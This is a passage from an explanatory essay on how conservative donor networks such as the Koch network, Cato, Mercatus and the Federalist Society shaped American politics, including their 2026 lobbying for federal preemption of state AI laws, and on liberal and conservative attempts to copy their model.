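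Students and professors at George Mason University had asked for years to see its agreements with the Charles Koch Foundation. The university had said that donors had no say in academic decisions. In April 2018 it released agreements, dated from 2003 to 2011, that supported professors connected with the Mercatus Center. Some let the donors pick members of the committees that chose the professors and help review the professors' performance. Ángel Cabrera, the university's president, told the faculty that the agreements fell short of the academic independence he expected.

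Cabrera also pointed out that the university had kept the final decision on every appointment, and the foundation said that its newer agreements had no such terms. Defenders could add that universities often consult the people who pay for a chair. But a donor who can help choose the committee rarely needs a veto to influence the appointment. The foundation also had a closer connection to the university through Fink, who ran Koch's charitable foundation, served on the Mercatus board, and sat on George Mason's governing board from 1997 to 2005. The students also sued to see agreements held by the university's private fundraising arm. They lost in 2019, when Virginia's supreme court ruled that the public records law did not cover the fundraising arm.

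The fight over Cato was about ownership. Unusually for a nonprofit, Cato had shareholders, who elected its board. Charles Koch, David Koch, Cato's president Ed Crane and its former chairman William Niskanen held equal blocks of shares. Niskanen died in October 2011. The Kochs argued that the shareholders' agreement required his widow to offer his shares back. That would have left the brothers with two of the three remaining blocks and control of the board. She kept the shares, and in early 2012 the Kochs sued in Kansas.

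Robert Levy, Cato's chairman, said that David Koch and two colleagues had told him they wanted Cato to supply intellectual ammunition for Americans for Prosperity. Crane's supporters thought this would end Cato's independence. Cato had opposed the Iraq war and the war on drugs, and its willingness to disagree with Republicans made it much more useful to them. Julian Sanchez, a Cato researcher, published a resignation letter that would take effect if the Kochs won. The brothers replied that they were enforcing a contract everyone had signed, and that they wanted Cato to be more effective, not more partisan.

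They settled in June 2012. Crane retired, the bank executive John Allison replaced him, and the shareholders' agreement ended, so the board now chooses its own members. Each side got something it wanted, although Cato's independence was probably worth more to the Kochs than the shares. If Levy's account is right, David Koch was asking Cato to do what Fink's model recommends for the middle stage, which is to produce what the last stage needs. A think tank that visibly does this loses much of its value, because readers start to discount its conclusions.

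### Stand Together, the 2026 elections and AI

David Koch left politics in 2018. In 2019 the network renamed itself Stand Together, and its leaders began to talk more about poverty, addiction and prisons, and to say they had been too partisan. Americans for Prosperity continued the election work. Its political committee, AFP Action, also operates under the names of the network's groups for veterans and Hispanic voters.

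In the 2026 congressional elections AFP Action reported $104.9 million of outside spending, all of it for Republicans or against Democrats. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Americans for Prosperity Action, INC. (AFP Action)*, which tracks federal filings, lists Koch's company and Stand Together as its biggest donors. The committee spent $15.2 million supporting Mike Rogers, who lost the Senate race in Michigan, and $12.7 million opposing Sherrod Brown, who won in Ohio. In the general-election races that had been called, only 2 per cent of its money had backed the winner. This was a very poor return, but the figure exaggerates the failure because committees like this spend most on close races, and Democrats won most of those in 2026.

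The network's groups have also argued that Congress should stop the states from regulating AI. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* asked Congress to override some state AI laws temporarily while it developed a national framework. The letter's 43 signatories argued that hundreds of state bills were creating a patchwork, that startups, unlike large companies, could not absorb the cost of complying, and that the United States would fall behind its rivals. They added that existing laws would still apply to AI in the meantime. According to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, Americans for Prosperity led the effort.

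The signatories included much of what Koch had funded since the 1970s. The network's veterans' and Hispanic groups signed separately, as did the 60 Plus Association and eleven state think tanks, among them the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and the Mackinac Center in Michigan. Adam Thierer, who signed for the R Street Institute, had spent more than a decade at Mercatus. His 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, published by Mercatus, argued that governments should let people try new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear. AI safety advocates reject that default for the most capable systems because they think some of the harms could be irreversible.

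The signatories gave no estimate of what state AI laws cost, and the number of bills is a weak substitute because most bills die. States enacted only about 15 per cent of the introduced bills that Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin traced to ALEC. Technology trade groups also signed, which invites Hayek's objection to relying on business support. But libertarians at Mercatus and Cato were making this kind of argument long before AI companies had much money to spend on politics, so there is little reason to think the industry paid for it.

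In March 2026 Americans for Prosperity and its Hispanic group, the LIBRE Initiative, signed another letter to Congress, which Independent Women (2026) published. The signatories endorsed President Trump's framework for national AI legislation and accused activists of spreading a "fear-based narrative" in state legislatures. They accepted that states should keep enforcing laws against fraud and harm to children.

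It is a little odd that these groups asked Washington to overrule the states, where they had built their staff and won many of their victories. Hertel-Fernandez noticed the same tension among ALEC's corporate members, who want one rule for the whole country but also want decisions made at the level of government where they have the most influence, which has usually been the states. On AI, state legislatures had become the places where supporters of regulation were getting a hearing.

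## How much the donors' money achieved, and what it could not control

The two best-known books about the conservative donors credit a few people with remaking American government. Jane Mayer's *Dark Money* argues that the Koch, Scaife, Olin and Bradley fortunes paid for a systematic plan to change American politics. In a radio interview, KCUR's *Dark Money* (2016), Mayer, a New Yorker journalist, said the plan began about four decades earlier, and cited a 1976 paper in which Charles Koch described a movement to destroy the "statist paradigm". She thought the network differed from other political donors because it paid for everything from programmes at 200 to 300 universities and colleges to groups that backed candidates. In another interview, Michigan Public's *'Hidden History' Of Koch Brothers Traces Their Childhood And Political Rise* (2016), she said she had counted 18 billionaires in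 the network during Barack Obama's first term, with a combined worth of $214 billion, though she added that they weren't spending all of it on politics.

Mayer's description of the organisations agrees with what political scientists have found, but it is less clear how much they achieved. When KCUR's interviewer suggested that the donors had failed, since Obama got much of his agenda through Congress and won a second term, Mayer replied that they were playing a long game and wanted to change the national conversation. That may be true, but if lost elections don't count against the theory, we can test it only if some other result would. The 1976 paper is good evidence of what Koch wanted but, like the Powell memorandum, much weaker evidence that it caused later events.

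### MacLean's case against James Buchanan

Nancy MacLean, a historian at Duke University, made a stronger claim in *Democracy in Chains* (2017). Her main subject is James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics. He helped to found public choice, which studies voters, politicians and officials on the assumption that they, like buyers and sellers, mostly pursue their own interests. MacLean argues that Buchanan developed it out of resentment at *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. She also argues that he guided the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet towards a constitution that restrained elected governments, and that he gave Charles Koch a strategy by which libertarians, who could not persuade a majority, would change the rules of government in small steps and hide from voters where the steps led.

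Many of the first critics were libertarians, some with ties to Koch. Teles and Henry Farrell, two political scientists who don't share Buchanan's politics, then examined her evidence in Boston Review and found it too weak to support her main claims.

MacLean's evidence that Koch adopted Buchanan's strategy is a speech Koch gave in January 1997, when he pledged $10 million to a centre named after Buchanan. Koch mentioned Buchanan twice, in passing, and praised a superior "technology" and a "framework", which MacLean took to mean Buchanan's ideas. Brian Doherty, a libertarian historian, pointed out that Koch was praising market principles and his own theory of business management.

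MacLean attributes a Chilean electoral system that favoured the right to Buchanan's advice, but Farrell and Teles report that the works she cites for this never mention him. He lectured in Chile and recommended strict limits on spending, but the constitution did not include them. In discussing *Brown*, she reads the phrase "individual liberty" in one of his letters as code for the southern way of life, without textual support. She has much better evidence that he promoted private schooling in Virginia while whites were resisting integration. Farrell and Teles think this shows an opportunist who would use segregationists to advance ideas he already held.

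They also warn against relying on letters to donors, since people tell donors what they want to hear. The warning applies equally to admiring histories of the conservative foundations.

Jennifer Burns, a historian at Stanford, found no evidence for MacLean's suggestion that John C. Calhoun, the nineteenth-century defender of slavery, was an important influence on Buchanan. A law professor who disliked MacLean's book chose the excerpts from Burns's 2018 review that appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Brutal Review of Nancy MacLean, Democracy in Chains*. Burns also objected to MacLean's treatment of the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written in a paper that weaker checks and balances would raise the chance of both a very good outcome and a very bad one. MacLean quoted only the part about the good outcome. U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Controversy over Democracy in Chains* defends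 her on the ground that Cowen was at least open to weaker checks and balances, which was undemocratic by her strict standard. But readers can't judge how open he was without the part she left out, and the same post notes that Cowen wrote in that paper that he favoured more democratic systems.

Economists who reviewed the book at length reached a similar verdict. In *The Sound of Silence*, Fleury and Marciano (2018) thought MacLean gave Buchanan too much weight and neglected the many others who had argued against government intervention. They also found misplaced citations and dubious conjectures.

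MacLean stood by her research in an interview, *Nancy MacLean Responds to Her Critics* (Perry, 2017), and said that she and Farrell disagreed about what counts as adequate evidence. Buchanan had written a paper for the Cato Institute on how opponents of Social Security, the public pension system, might split its supporters, and she said the right had followed his advice ever since. For her account of his advice in Chile, she had quoted the regime's leading newspaper and his own letter of thanks to an official. She pointed out that two George Mason economists, including Cowen, had themselves called Calhoun a precursor of public choice. She also complained that many critics had taken Koch money without disclosing it, and that they avoided her central point about libertarians giving up on persuading the majority.

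The complaint about disclosure is fair, because the conflict of interest is real, but it does not answer Farrell, whom Perry describes as a man of the left. The Chilean documents show that Buchanan gave advice, but not that anyone took it, and two thinkers can resemble each other without one having influenced the other. Farrell and Teles found the Social Security paper to be ordinary academic analysis. The Cato plan that supposedly grew out of it names several experts but not Buchanan. Farrell and Teles accept that Koch's private papers might one day prove MacLean right.

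Even if she is right about the strategy, it did not work on her main example, Social Security. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed letting workers put part of their Social Security taxes into private accounts. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, but neither voted on the proposal.

### What else could have moved the country right

Business would have gained from many of the donors' ideas and might have promoted them anyway, as Schambra argued. The historian Rick Perlstein, in Crooked Timber's *Teles Seminar*, recalls telling Democratic senators that interests move politics far more than ideas do. Business interests explain tax cuts and limits on unions fairly well, but they explain less well the attack on licensing and other rules that protect established companies. Until 1978, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board set air fares and decided which airlines could fly where.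 Congress then took away most of this power, under a Democratic president and over the objections of most large airlines.

Public choice had helped explain why such a board would end up serving the airlines. Farrell and Teles argue that the theory spread partly because it filled a gap in economics. The leading textbooks of the 1950s and 1960s explained how markets fail and assumed that governments could fix the failures, while Buchanan and his followers showed that governments fail too. Donors paid for much of this work, but economists who disliked Buchanan's politics also found it useful.

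Stagflation, high inflation combined with high unemployment, gave politicians a reason to look for new ideas. In the 1960s many economists had thought that a government could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. By 1980 the United States had inflation of 13.5 per cent and unemployment of about 7 per cent. Milton Friedman had argued in 1967 that the trade-off would not last, and events made him look right. Friedman was a professor at Chicago with a regular column in *Newsweek*, so he would have had an audience without the newer donors. Those donors may have mattered more later, when officials needed detailed proposals from people ready to take jobs in government.

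The conservative legal movement got its judges through elections. In the 1960s both parties had liberal and conservative wings. Conservative white southerners then gradually left the Democrats, and by 2016 almost any Republican senator could be expected to vote for a conservative judge. Trump, who went on to appoint three justices, won that year's election by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, a margin so small that no foundation can take much credit for the result.

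Winning elections was not enough to end the constitutional right to abortion, however. From 1969 to 1991 Republican presidents appointed ten new justices in a row, but in 1992 a Court with eight Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee upheld the core of that right. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush had appointed three of the five justices in the majority. In 2022 a majority made up entirely of Republican appointees ended the right. The Federalist Society and its donors most plausibly contributed to the difference between these two outcomes, because they gave later presidents better information about how a nominee would vote.

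### Which side spent more

Whether liberals or conservatives had more money in these contests depends heavily on what one counts. Conservatives often point out that liberals had more, which would mean that money alone did not decide the outcome.

The political scientist Andrew Rich compares foundations' grants to policy institutes in *War of Ideas* (Stanford Social Innovation Review). Howard Husock of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, replies to Mayer in *The Right Is Disarming in Philanthropy's War of Ideas* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2017). *Liberal Hegemony in Public Policy Spending* (The American Conservative) gives totals from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits.

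| What is counted | Year | Conservative | Liberal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on think tanks with a clear ideology | 1996 | $156.4 million | $47.8 million | Stanford Social Innovation Review |
| Grants to policy institutes from 12 foundations on each side | 2002 | $29.5 million | $37 million | Stanford Social Innovation Review |
| Assets of 64 foundations interested in policy | 2014 | $7.4 billion | $38.4 billion | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
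| Total revenue of policy charities that five foundations on each side supported | 2018 | $2.2 billion | $8.1 billion | The American Conservative |
| Election spending by "dark money" groups | 2014 | $140 million | $39 million | The American Conservative |
| Election spending by "dark money" groups | 2018 | $42 million | $81 million | The American Conservative |

Rich found that among think tanks with a clear ideology, conservative ones had more than three times as much money as liberal ones in 1996. He found another $319 million going to think tanks without a clear ideology, such as Brookings. Whether liberals had more money in the 1990s therefore depends on whether Brookings counts as liberal. Conservatives tended to think it did, but Rich disagrees because Brookings was not trying to change the country's ideological direction.

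Rich's grant totals also leave out universities, where the conservative foundations gave heavily. An essay in The American Prospect describes a study of 12 such foundations in which academic programmes, national think tanks and advocacy groups together received 80 per cent of the investment.

Husock's figures are for foundations' assets. The law requires foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, but among those in his study that planned to close, the conservative ones were paying out nearly 15 per cent and the liberal ones 7.6 per cent. The gap between conservative and liberal giving was therefore probably smaller than the gap in assets.

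The Capital Research Center's total is the least informative. It counts all the income of any policy charity that received a grant from one of the chosen foundations. A charity with $50,000 from the Ford Foundation and $20 million from its own members adds $20.05 million to the liberal side. The comparison with 2014, which shows liberal funding rising by 10 per cent, is also doubtful because the center replaced some of the foundations between the two studies.

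In law, liberals probably did have more money. Levine reports in *Steve Teles' The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* that liberal legal scholarship, teaching and advocacy had far more funding than their conservative counterparts ever did, especially counting the salaries of liberal law professors. Most of a professor's salary pays for teaching subjects such as contracts or property law, which has no political purpose. But the salary also gave liberal professors time to write articles and advise lawyers, work that conservatives outside the universities needed donors to fund.

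Rich attributes the conservatives' success to how they spent the money. The Bradley Foundation gave policy institutes about $3.8 million in 2000 to use as they saw fit. The Mott Foundation, which is more liberal, gave them slightly more in total but tied all but $460,000 to particular projects. The Heritage Foundation also spent about 20 per cent of its budget on public and government affairs, while Brookings spent 3 per cent on communications. The categories differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. Levine, whose salary came largely from liberal foundations, agreed that simpler proposals and more general support would help, but suspected that people like him had an interest in keeping the existing system because they knew how to work it.

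These comparisons are good evidence that conservatives didn't simply outspend everyone else, but they don't show that the money was unimportant. A million dollars may change more when it pays for the only conservative programme at a law school than when it pays for the tenth liberal one.

### How one could tell what the money did

Measuring the effect of the donors' money would require knowing what would have happened without it. Suppose donors open think tanks in 20 states, 16 of which have Republican legislatures, and not in 20 others, 8 of which do. If a tax bill passes in three quarters of the Republican states in each group and in no other states, it passes in 12 states with think tanks and 6 without. The think tanks would seem to have doubled the bill's chances, but the difference would come entirely from donors having opened them mostly where Republicans were already in power.

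Even that conclusion could be wrong. If the donors had earlier helped Republicans win those legislatures, comparing only Republican states would leave out the money's most important effect. Researchers would need to know which party controlled each state before the donors arrived.

Evidence is better when funding starts or stops for reasons unrelated to the cause's prospects. The study of Manne's courses for judges was able to use the queue for places in this way, but it covers only one programme, and the study of model bills had nothing similar. The Olin Foundation closed in 2005 because its founder had not wanted it to outlive the people who shared his views. Researchers could therefore compare law school programmes that had depended on it with similar ones that had other funds, to see which kept hiring and publishing.

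This kind of comparison works for courses, offices and grants, but much less well for an idea that spreads to the whole country, because no unaffected part is left to compare. It also can't divide the credit among several causes that were all necessary. If a deregulation bill needed both an economic crisis and a ready-made proposal to pass, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of its passage was due to the donor who paid for the proposal.

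Levine notes that conservatives lost many of their central causes. The Koch network had several failures of its own. For example, it spent years trying to repeal Obama's health insurance law, which is still in force.

### Koch and Trump

In January 2016 Mayer told KCUR that Charles Koch wanted the Republican Party to "go where he is", and that Americans for Prosperity rivalled the party in size. Six months later the party nominated Donald Trump, who wanted high tariffs and much less immigration. The network stayed out of the presidential race that year. In 2017 it opposed Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and in 2018 it began campaigning against his tariffs and pressed for legal status for immigrants brought to the country as children. Trump replied that the Koch brothers had become "a total joke in real Republican circles".

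The Koch network got things it wanted from Trump, including a large tax cut in 2017 and conservative judges, but most Republican politicians already wanted those. Where Koch and Republican voters disagreed, the voters usually prevailed.

The 2024 primary was a more direct test. In November 2023 Americans for Prosperity's political committee endorsed Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina, as the candidate who could defeat Trump for the nomination. It supported her with advertising and its staff in the states. She lost the South Carolina primary in February 2024, and the committee stopped spending on her campaign the next day.

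Haley might have lost however much help she had, so her defeat is weak evidence of how good the organisation was. It does show that the donors could tell their staff whom to support but could not control the Republicans the staff had organised against Obama, most of whom preferred Trump. By 2026 the network and the president were on the same side again, this time over AI regulation.

### The tariff cases and the attack on Leo

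In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner under a 1977 law on national emergencies. Several donor-funded law firms sued to block the tariffs. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which has received money from groups tied to both Koch and Leonard Leo, sued in early April on behalf of a stationery company in Florida. Pacific Legal Foundation sued later that month. The Liberty Justice Center, a libertarian firm from Illinois, represented V.O.S. Selections, a New York wine importer, and four other small businesses. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason, worked with the center on the case.

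On May 28, 2025, the Court of International Trade ruled for the wine importer and the other businesses. The next day Trump wrote that the Federalist Society had given him bad advice on judges in his first term and called Leo a "sleazebag". Leo replied that he was grateful to Trump for transforming the courts.

The attack made little sense as an explanation of that ruling. Reagan, Obama and Trump had each appointed one of the three judges. Trump's appointee was a Democrat who had worked on trade for the Obama administration, and Trump had chosen him for a court on which the law limits how many judges may come from one party. The complaint was more accurate about the judiciary as a whole. The Society's lawyers had told Trump how his nominees reasoned, and some of that reasoning limits presidents. Trump could stop taking the lawyers' advice, but neither he nor the donors could remove the judges.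 Barre Seid, who financed Leo's trust, had also given up control of the money he gave.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs on February 20, 2026 (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The law lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. According to Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the majority held that this does not necessarily include a power to tax them, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

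The six Republican appointees split three to three. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* lists John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett in the majority with the three Democratic appointees, and Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh in dissent. Leo had helped Trump choose Gorsuch, Barrett and Kavanaugh. A donor who paid for the Society to get free trade would have won two of those three votes, while a donor who wanted a strong president would have won only Kavanaugh's.

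The donor-funded firms played a large part in the result, though perhaps not a necessary one. The Court heard the wine importer's case together with that of a toy company, Learning Resources, which had hired an ordinary commercial law firm. The justices upheld the judgment in the importer's case and ordered the toy company's case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction (*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*). But twelve states had also sued in the Court of International Trade and won, so the question would probably have reached the Supreme Court without any donor's help.

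It is less clear whether these firms would defy their donors, since many of the donors dislike tariffs as much as the lawyers do. A donor who supported Trump could have refused to give again, but legal ethics rules would have stopped that donor from running the case, because a lawyer has to follow the client's interests and may not let whoever pays direct the work.

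## Attempts to copy the model, 2001 to 2017

Liberals began copying the conservative organisations long before anyone knew how much those organisations had achieved. The copies are a rough test of why the originals worked. A competent copy should do well if the design was responsible, but may do little if the originals worked because of the situation conservatives were in.

### A Federalist Society for liberals

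In 1999 students of Peter Rubin, a law professor at Georgetown University, founded the Madison Society, partly as a counterweight to the school's Federalist Society chapter. In 2001, according to Georgetown Law, Rubin and a small group of progressive lawyers launched it nationally as the American Constitution Society. The timing helped, because the Supreme Court had just stopped the Florida recount, making George W. Bush president, and many liberal lawyers wanted somewhere to organise. Heather Gerken, the faculty adviser to Harvard Law School's new chapter, said in the school's account of it that the left had not been nearly as organised or coherent as the Federalists.

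About five years after the American Constitution Society (ACS) was launched, one of its founders wrote in The Nation's *ACS v. Federalists* that it used many of the Federalist Society's techniques "in pursuit of liberal ends". ACS spread quickly among students. Before its first convention, in the early 2000s, Fox News reported that it had started 80 law school chapters, while the Federalist Society had about 150. ACS was much weaker among practising lawyers, with chapters in 4 cities compared with the Federalist Society's 60. About 6,000 people took part in ACS activities, compared with 30,000 for the Federalist Society. ACS now has 250 chapters, according to Georgetown Law.

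The society's benefit to its members is harder to judge. When Barack Obama took office in 2009, ABA Journal's *Opening Statements* predicted that his administration would include many of them, and cited Eric Holder, the attorney general, and Lisa Brown, the White House staff secretary. But Holder did not owe his prominence to the society, since he had been deputy attorney general under Bill Clinton before it existed. Chilton, in *The Market for FedSoc*, reports that liberal law students often complain that joining won't get them good notes for the federal courts course, let alone a good clerkship. The Federalist Society, by contrast, has a reputation for helping its members' careers, though Chilton notes that he is not a member himself.

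One likely reason is that employers learn very little from a student's membership of the liberal American Constitution Society, whereas joining the Federalist Society in the 1980s made a student stand out. Liberal students were common, and law schools already provided most of the network that the liberal society offered, since these students could meet sympathetic professors and judges in class.

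Conservatives tend to prefer another explanation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The American Constitution Society Still Does Not Have A Competing Theory* (2026) argues that the society lacks ideas, not money or power. The post responds to Jeffrey Toobin's New York Times column about the society's president, Phil Brest. Brest told Toobin that liberals needed an "affirmative message" about how to interpret the Constitution and could not just say they weren't originalists. Toobin found that Brest had no clear answer on what liberal judges should stand for.

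The post's tone is gloating, but Brest concedes much of its argument. In the American Constitution Society's defence, the Federalist Society's members also argued for years before they agreed on a theory. Liberals also had less need of a theory in 2001, because they were mostly defending precedents they liked and could simply cite them. That stopped being enough once the Court began to overturn them, and the American Constitution Society has now had 25 years to argue about a theory of its own.

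### The Democracy Alliance

Rob Stein, who had been chief of staff at the Commerce Department under Clinton, wanted liberals to copy the conservative donors themselves. In the months before the 2004 election he travelled around the country showing wealthy Democrats a slide show, "The Conservative Message Machine's Money Matrix", about how a few rich families had spent decades building think tanks, advocacy groups and media. After John Kerry lost, the families of George Soros and Peter Lewis put up seed money, and in April 2005 about fifty of the country's richest liberals met in Scottsdale, Arizona, to found the Democracy Alliance.

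Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues compared the Alliance with the Koch seminars, which had started two years earlier. Members of the Alliance, called partners, paid $30,000 a year in dues and promised to give at least $200,000 a year, twice the Koch minimum, to groups on an approved list. They usually sent the money directly to the groups. The founders had meant to support a small number of very effective organisations, but many partners already had favourite causes, and each had a reason to press for those causes to be added to the list.

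The table shows what happened. In later years the partners include labour unions and foundations.

| Year | Partners | Groups and funds on the main list | Gifts to the main list | Other approved groups | Gifts to those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 82 | 9 | $32.9 million | – | – |
| 2008 | 98 | 32 | $55.6 million | – | – |
| 2011 | 85 | 33 | $45.2 million | – | – |
| 2012 | 92 | 19 | $39.1 million | 96 | $55.7 million |
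| 2016 | 113 | 43 | $71.0 million | 143 | $75.0 million |

The average gift to a group on the main list fell from about $3.7 million in 2005 to $1.4 million in 2011. The Alliance then cut the list from 33 groups to 19, but in the same year it approved 96 other groups that partners could support instead. Those 96 received more money in total than the groups on the main list.

The Koch network, by contrast, kept most of its money within its own organisations after the 2012 election. In the 2012 cycle it had given about half of its political grants to outside organisations such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Rifle Association. When Obama won again, its leaders postponed the January seminar to April so that they could work out what had gone wrong. In 2013 and 2014 Freedom Partners, its main political fund, concentrated its grants on eight groups that the network controlled.

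The two groups' meetings differed in the same way. At the Alliance's spring 2010 conference, leaders from three quarters of the recommended groups appeared on panels, and one session had ten speakers. At the Koch seminar that June, 12 of the 15 sessions were for all attendees, and Richard Fink, Charles Koch's strategist, introduced newcomers to the plan.

The political scientists think these rules weakened liberals considerably in the fight over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Obama's health law offered states federal money to cover more people, and in 2012 the Supreme Court let each state decide whether to take it. Americans for Prosperity worked more on opposing the expansion than on any other issue. It organised rallies, flooded legislators' inboxes and ran advertisements against Republicans who considered accepting the money. On the other side,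 Health Care for America Now, a coalition of some 900 groups, had helped to pass the law with tens of millions of dollars from a foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies. The coalition wound down most of its work at the end of 2013.

The Democracy Alliance was an obvious candidate to replace it, especially after hiring Gara LaMarche as its president in 2014, since he had run Atlantic Philanthropies when it funded the coalition. Yet the Alliance did little. From spring 2010 to autumn 2015, only eight panels or events at its conferences mentioned the health law, most of them before the 2012 ruling. The cause had supporters in the Alliance, but too few partners made it a priority, and nobody at the centre could direct their money to it.

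Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues consider two other explanations for the Koch network's greater effect, and there is evidence against both. The first is that most billionaires are conservative, but by 2012 Democratic donors made up about 40 per cent of the donors among the 400 richest Americans, and the Alliance at first had more members than the Koch seminars. The second is that conservatives agree with one another more, but the Koch donors disagreed about abortion, gay marriage and Donald Trump, and the seminars kept social issues off the programme.

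These are good answers, but they don't quite show that the rules made the difference. Charles Koch already had a strategy and a set of organisations when he started inviting other donors, and anyone who disliked his direction could stay away. Stein was recruiting people who had given to environmental or abortion-rights groups for years. If he had insisted on deciding where their money went, very few might have joined. The evidence is also uneven, which makes the Alliance's muddles easier to see. The Alliance gave the researchers its conference programmes and grant lists, and one of them, Theda Skocpol, had spoken at three of its conferences, whereas much of what they know about the Koch seminars comes from leaks.

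A political side can also succeed with a weak donor club. The health law passed with very little help from the Alliance, because liberals had unions, foundations and a coalition with directors in as many as 45 states. Stein's slide show was less useful as a guide to what liberals already had, because it had concentrated on what they lacked and conservatives had.

The Alliance has kept its broad membership. *In a Fast-Changing Political Landscape, How Is the Democracy Alliance Evolving?* (2022) reports that its president, Pamela Shifman, still described the task as organising progressive wealth, most of it unorganised. From 2014 the Alliance had also recommended support for the State Innovation Exchange, a group meant to rival ALEC, though in its first years the exchange was strongest in states that were already liberal. The Alliance's newest priority is media. Shifman told Weigel (2026),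 in *Progressive megadonors bet big on content creators*, that it plans to invest "tens of millions" of dollars in new media sources because liberals had relied too much on television and paid advertising in 2024.

### Federalist Societies for doctors, managers and diplomats

Conservatives copied the model too. By about 2011, their donors were paying for three new student societies, which Philanthropy Roundtable described in their early stages.

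| Society | Field | Parent organisation | Yearly budget | Reach in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Rush Society | Medicine | Pacific Research Institute | $450,000 | Chapters at 17 medical schools, 10 of which had held events |
| Adam Smith Society | Business | Manhattan Institute | Not given | One chapter, at Harvard, with a target of ten |
| Alexander Hamilton Society | Foreign policy | None | Up to $750,000 | Students and faculty at 27 or more schools |

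Eugene Meyer, who ran the Federalist Society, advised the founders of the medical and business societies. He believed serious debates would attract the best students in any field. All three societies planned to hold campus debates, and the Alexander Hamilton Society also copied the Federalist Society's rule against taking positions of its own. Some of their donors, including the Bradley Foundation, had helped fund the conservative legal movement.

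Medicine and business were less promising than law. Sally Pipes, a critic of government-run health care who started the Benjamin Rush Society in 2008, found that medical students had time for it in their first year but felt overwhelmed by their second. Business students were thinking about their next job by their second year. Meyer had once tried to start Federalist Society chapters at business schools but gave up because they were too far from the society's purpose. Marilyn Fedak, the investor who founded the Adam Smith Society, also had to explain why business schools needed a group in favour of capitalism. She said they taught students how to run companies but not why free markets were good for society.

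All three societies were doing respectably in 2011, at least by their own measures. The Benjamin Rush Society reported that one debate in Colorado had moved 10 per cent of a crowd of 200 towards free-market health care. But a show of hands after a debate is weak evidence of what those students will think as doctors, and 2011 was much too early to judge the societies by their alumni. The Federalist Society had also been a modest student group three years after it began.

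Philanthropy Roundtable noticed that students had started the Federalist Society, while donors, professors and think tanks had started the newer societies and then looked for students. A donor who pays for a society's first chapter finds out only afterwards whether students want it.

The societies also had no position like a judgeship to help their members reach. The president appoints federal judges for life, and judges' views about law shape their daily work. A doctor's opinion of public health insurance makes little difference to how he or she sets a broken arm, and no president appoints the managers of private companies. Foreign policy is closer to law, since a new president has to fill hundreds of posts and wants people who share the administration's outlook. The Alexander Hamilton Society therefore probably had the best chance of the three of repeating the Federalist Society's success,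 but its alumni would hold their posts for a few years at a time, not for life.

### Teles's advice to imitators

Teles had warned against this sort of copying in his 2008 history of the conservative legal movement, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes at length. He thought the worst mistake would be to make "carbon copies" of the conservatives' organisations. The Federalist Society succeeded because it dealt with specific weaknesses of the conservative movement and the specific way liberals had entrenched themselves in the profession, so people with other problems would need to invent something else.

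Teles thought imitators should copy how conservatives had behaved. Conservatives had criticised their own side honestly, above all in the Horowitz report. They got their results from new organisations, while the older ones changed much later or not at all. They also changed their ideas, whereas Teles saw the liberals of his time working mainly on how to present theirs.

Teles advised donors to spread their bets, learn from the results, and not expect too much from a grand plan. He also advised them to accept vague, distant and hard-to-measure goals if they trusted the people doing the work. The conservative donors knew their grantees well and relied on their own judgement and on what friends in the movement told them. Teles thought this could work better, for a goal like changing the climate of opinion, than precise measures that leave out the most important results.

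The Democracy Alliance spread its bets across dozens of groups but did not learn from the results. A donor who does this has to be able to stop funding the groups that fail, and every group on the Alliance's list had a partner who would defend it. The Koch network made fewer bets and could abandon them more easily.

Trust and honest criticism can conflict. The conservative donors trusted the people running their first law firms until Horowitz told them how poor the work was. A donor who relies on friends in the movement for information will mostly hear what its members believe about it. The advice is therefore safer for a donor who occasionally pays someone blunt to review the grants and is prepared to act on the findings.

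Teles's preference for new organisations also has exceptions. The Olin Foundation did some of its best work by paying for new programmes at established universities, namely Yale, Harvard and Chicago. The American Constitution Society was a new organisation, but it mostly copied an old one. More generally, Teles drew his lessons from one movement that won. Less has been written about movements that lost, some of which may also have had patient donors who trusted their grantees.

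In a later interview, *What Can Philanthropy Do to Curb Polarization?*, Teles more specifically advised donors to pick a technical and seemingly boring subject, learn it thoroughly and fund good organisations over the long term. One of his examples was the state laws that make carmakers sell through independent dealers. The dealers lobby for these laws and almost nobody lobbies for car buyers, so a patient donor could fund advocacy on the buyers' behalf.

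He also pointed out a drawback of the whole approach. Since the 1960s, foundations had paid for professional groups without members, which claim to speak for people they don't answer to. On the right, he thought, this had encouraged policies on trade and public pensions that suited libertarian donors better than conservative voters. That would help to explain why the Koch network had so little influence over Republicans once Trump offered an alternative.

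### Effective altruists study the precedent

In the same interview, Teles praised Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for its grants to the campaign for more housing. By then, people in effective altruism had been reading about the free-market movement for some years, and one had studied Teles's book.

In late 2016, Vaughan told effective altruists in *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* how Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman and their allies had gone from outcasts to government advisers in about forty years. He chose them because they had succeeded and seemed to have done so deliberately, whereas many movements grow out of unplanned events.

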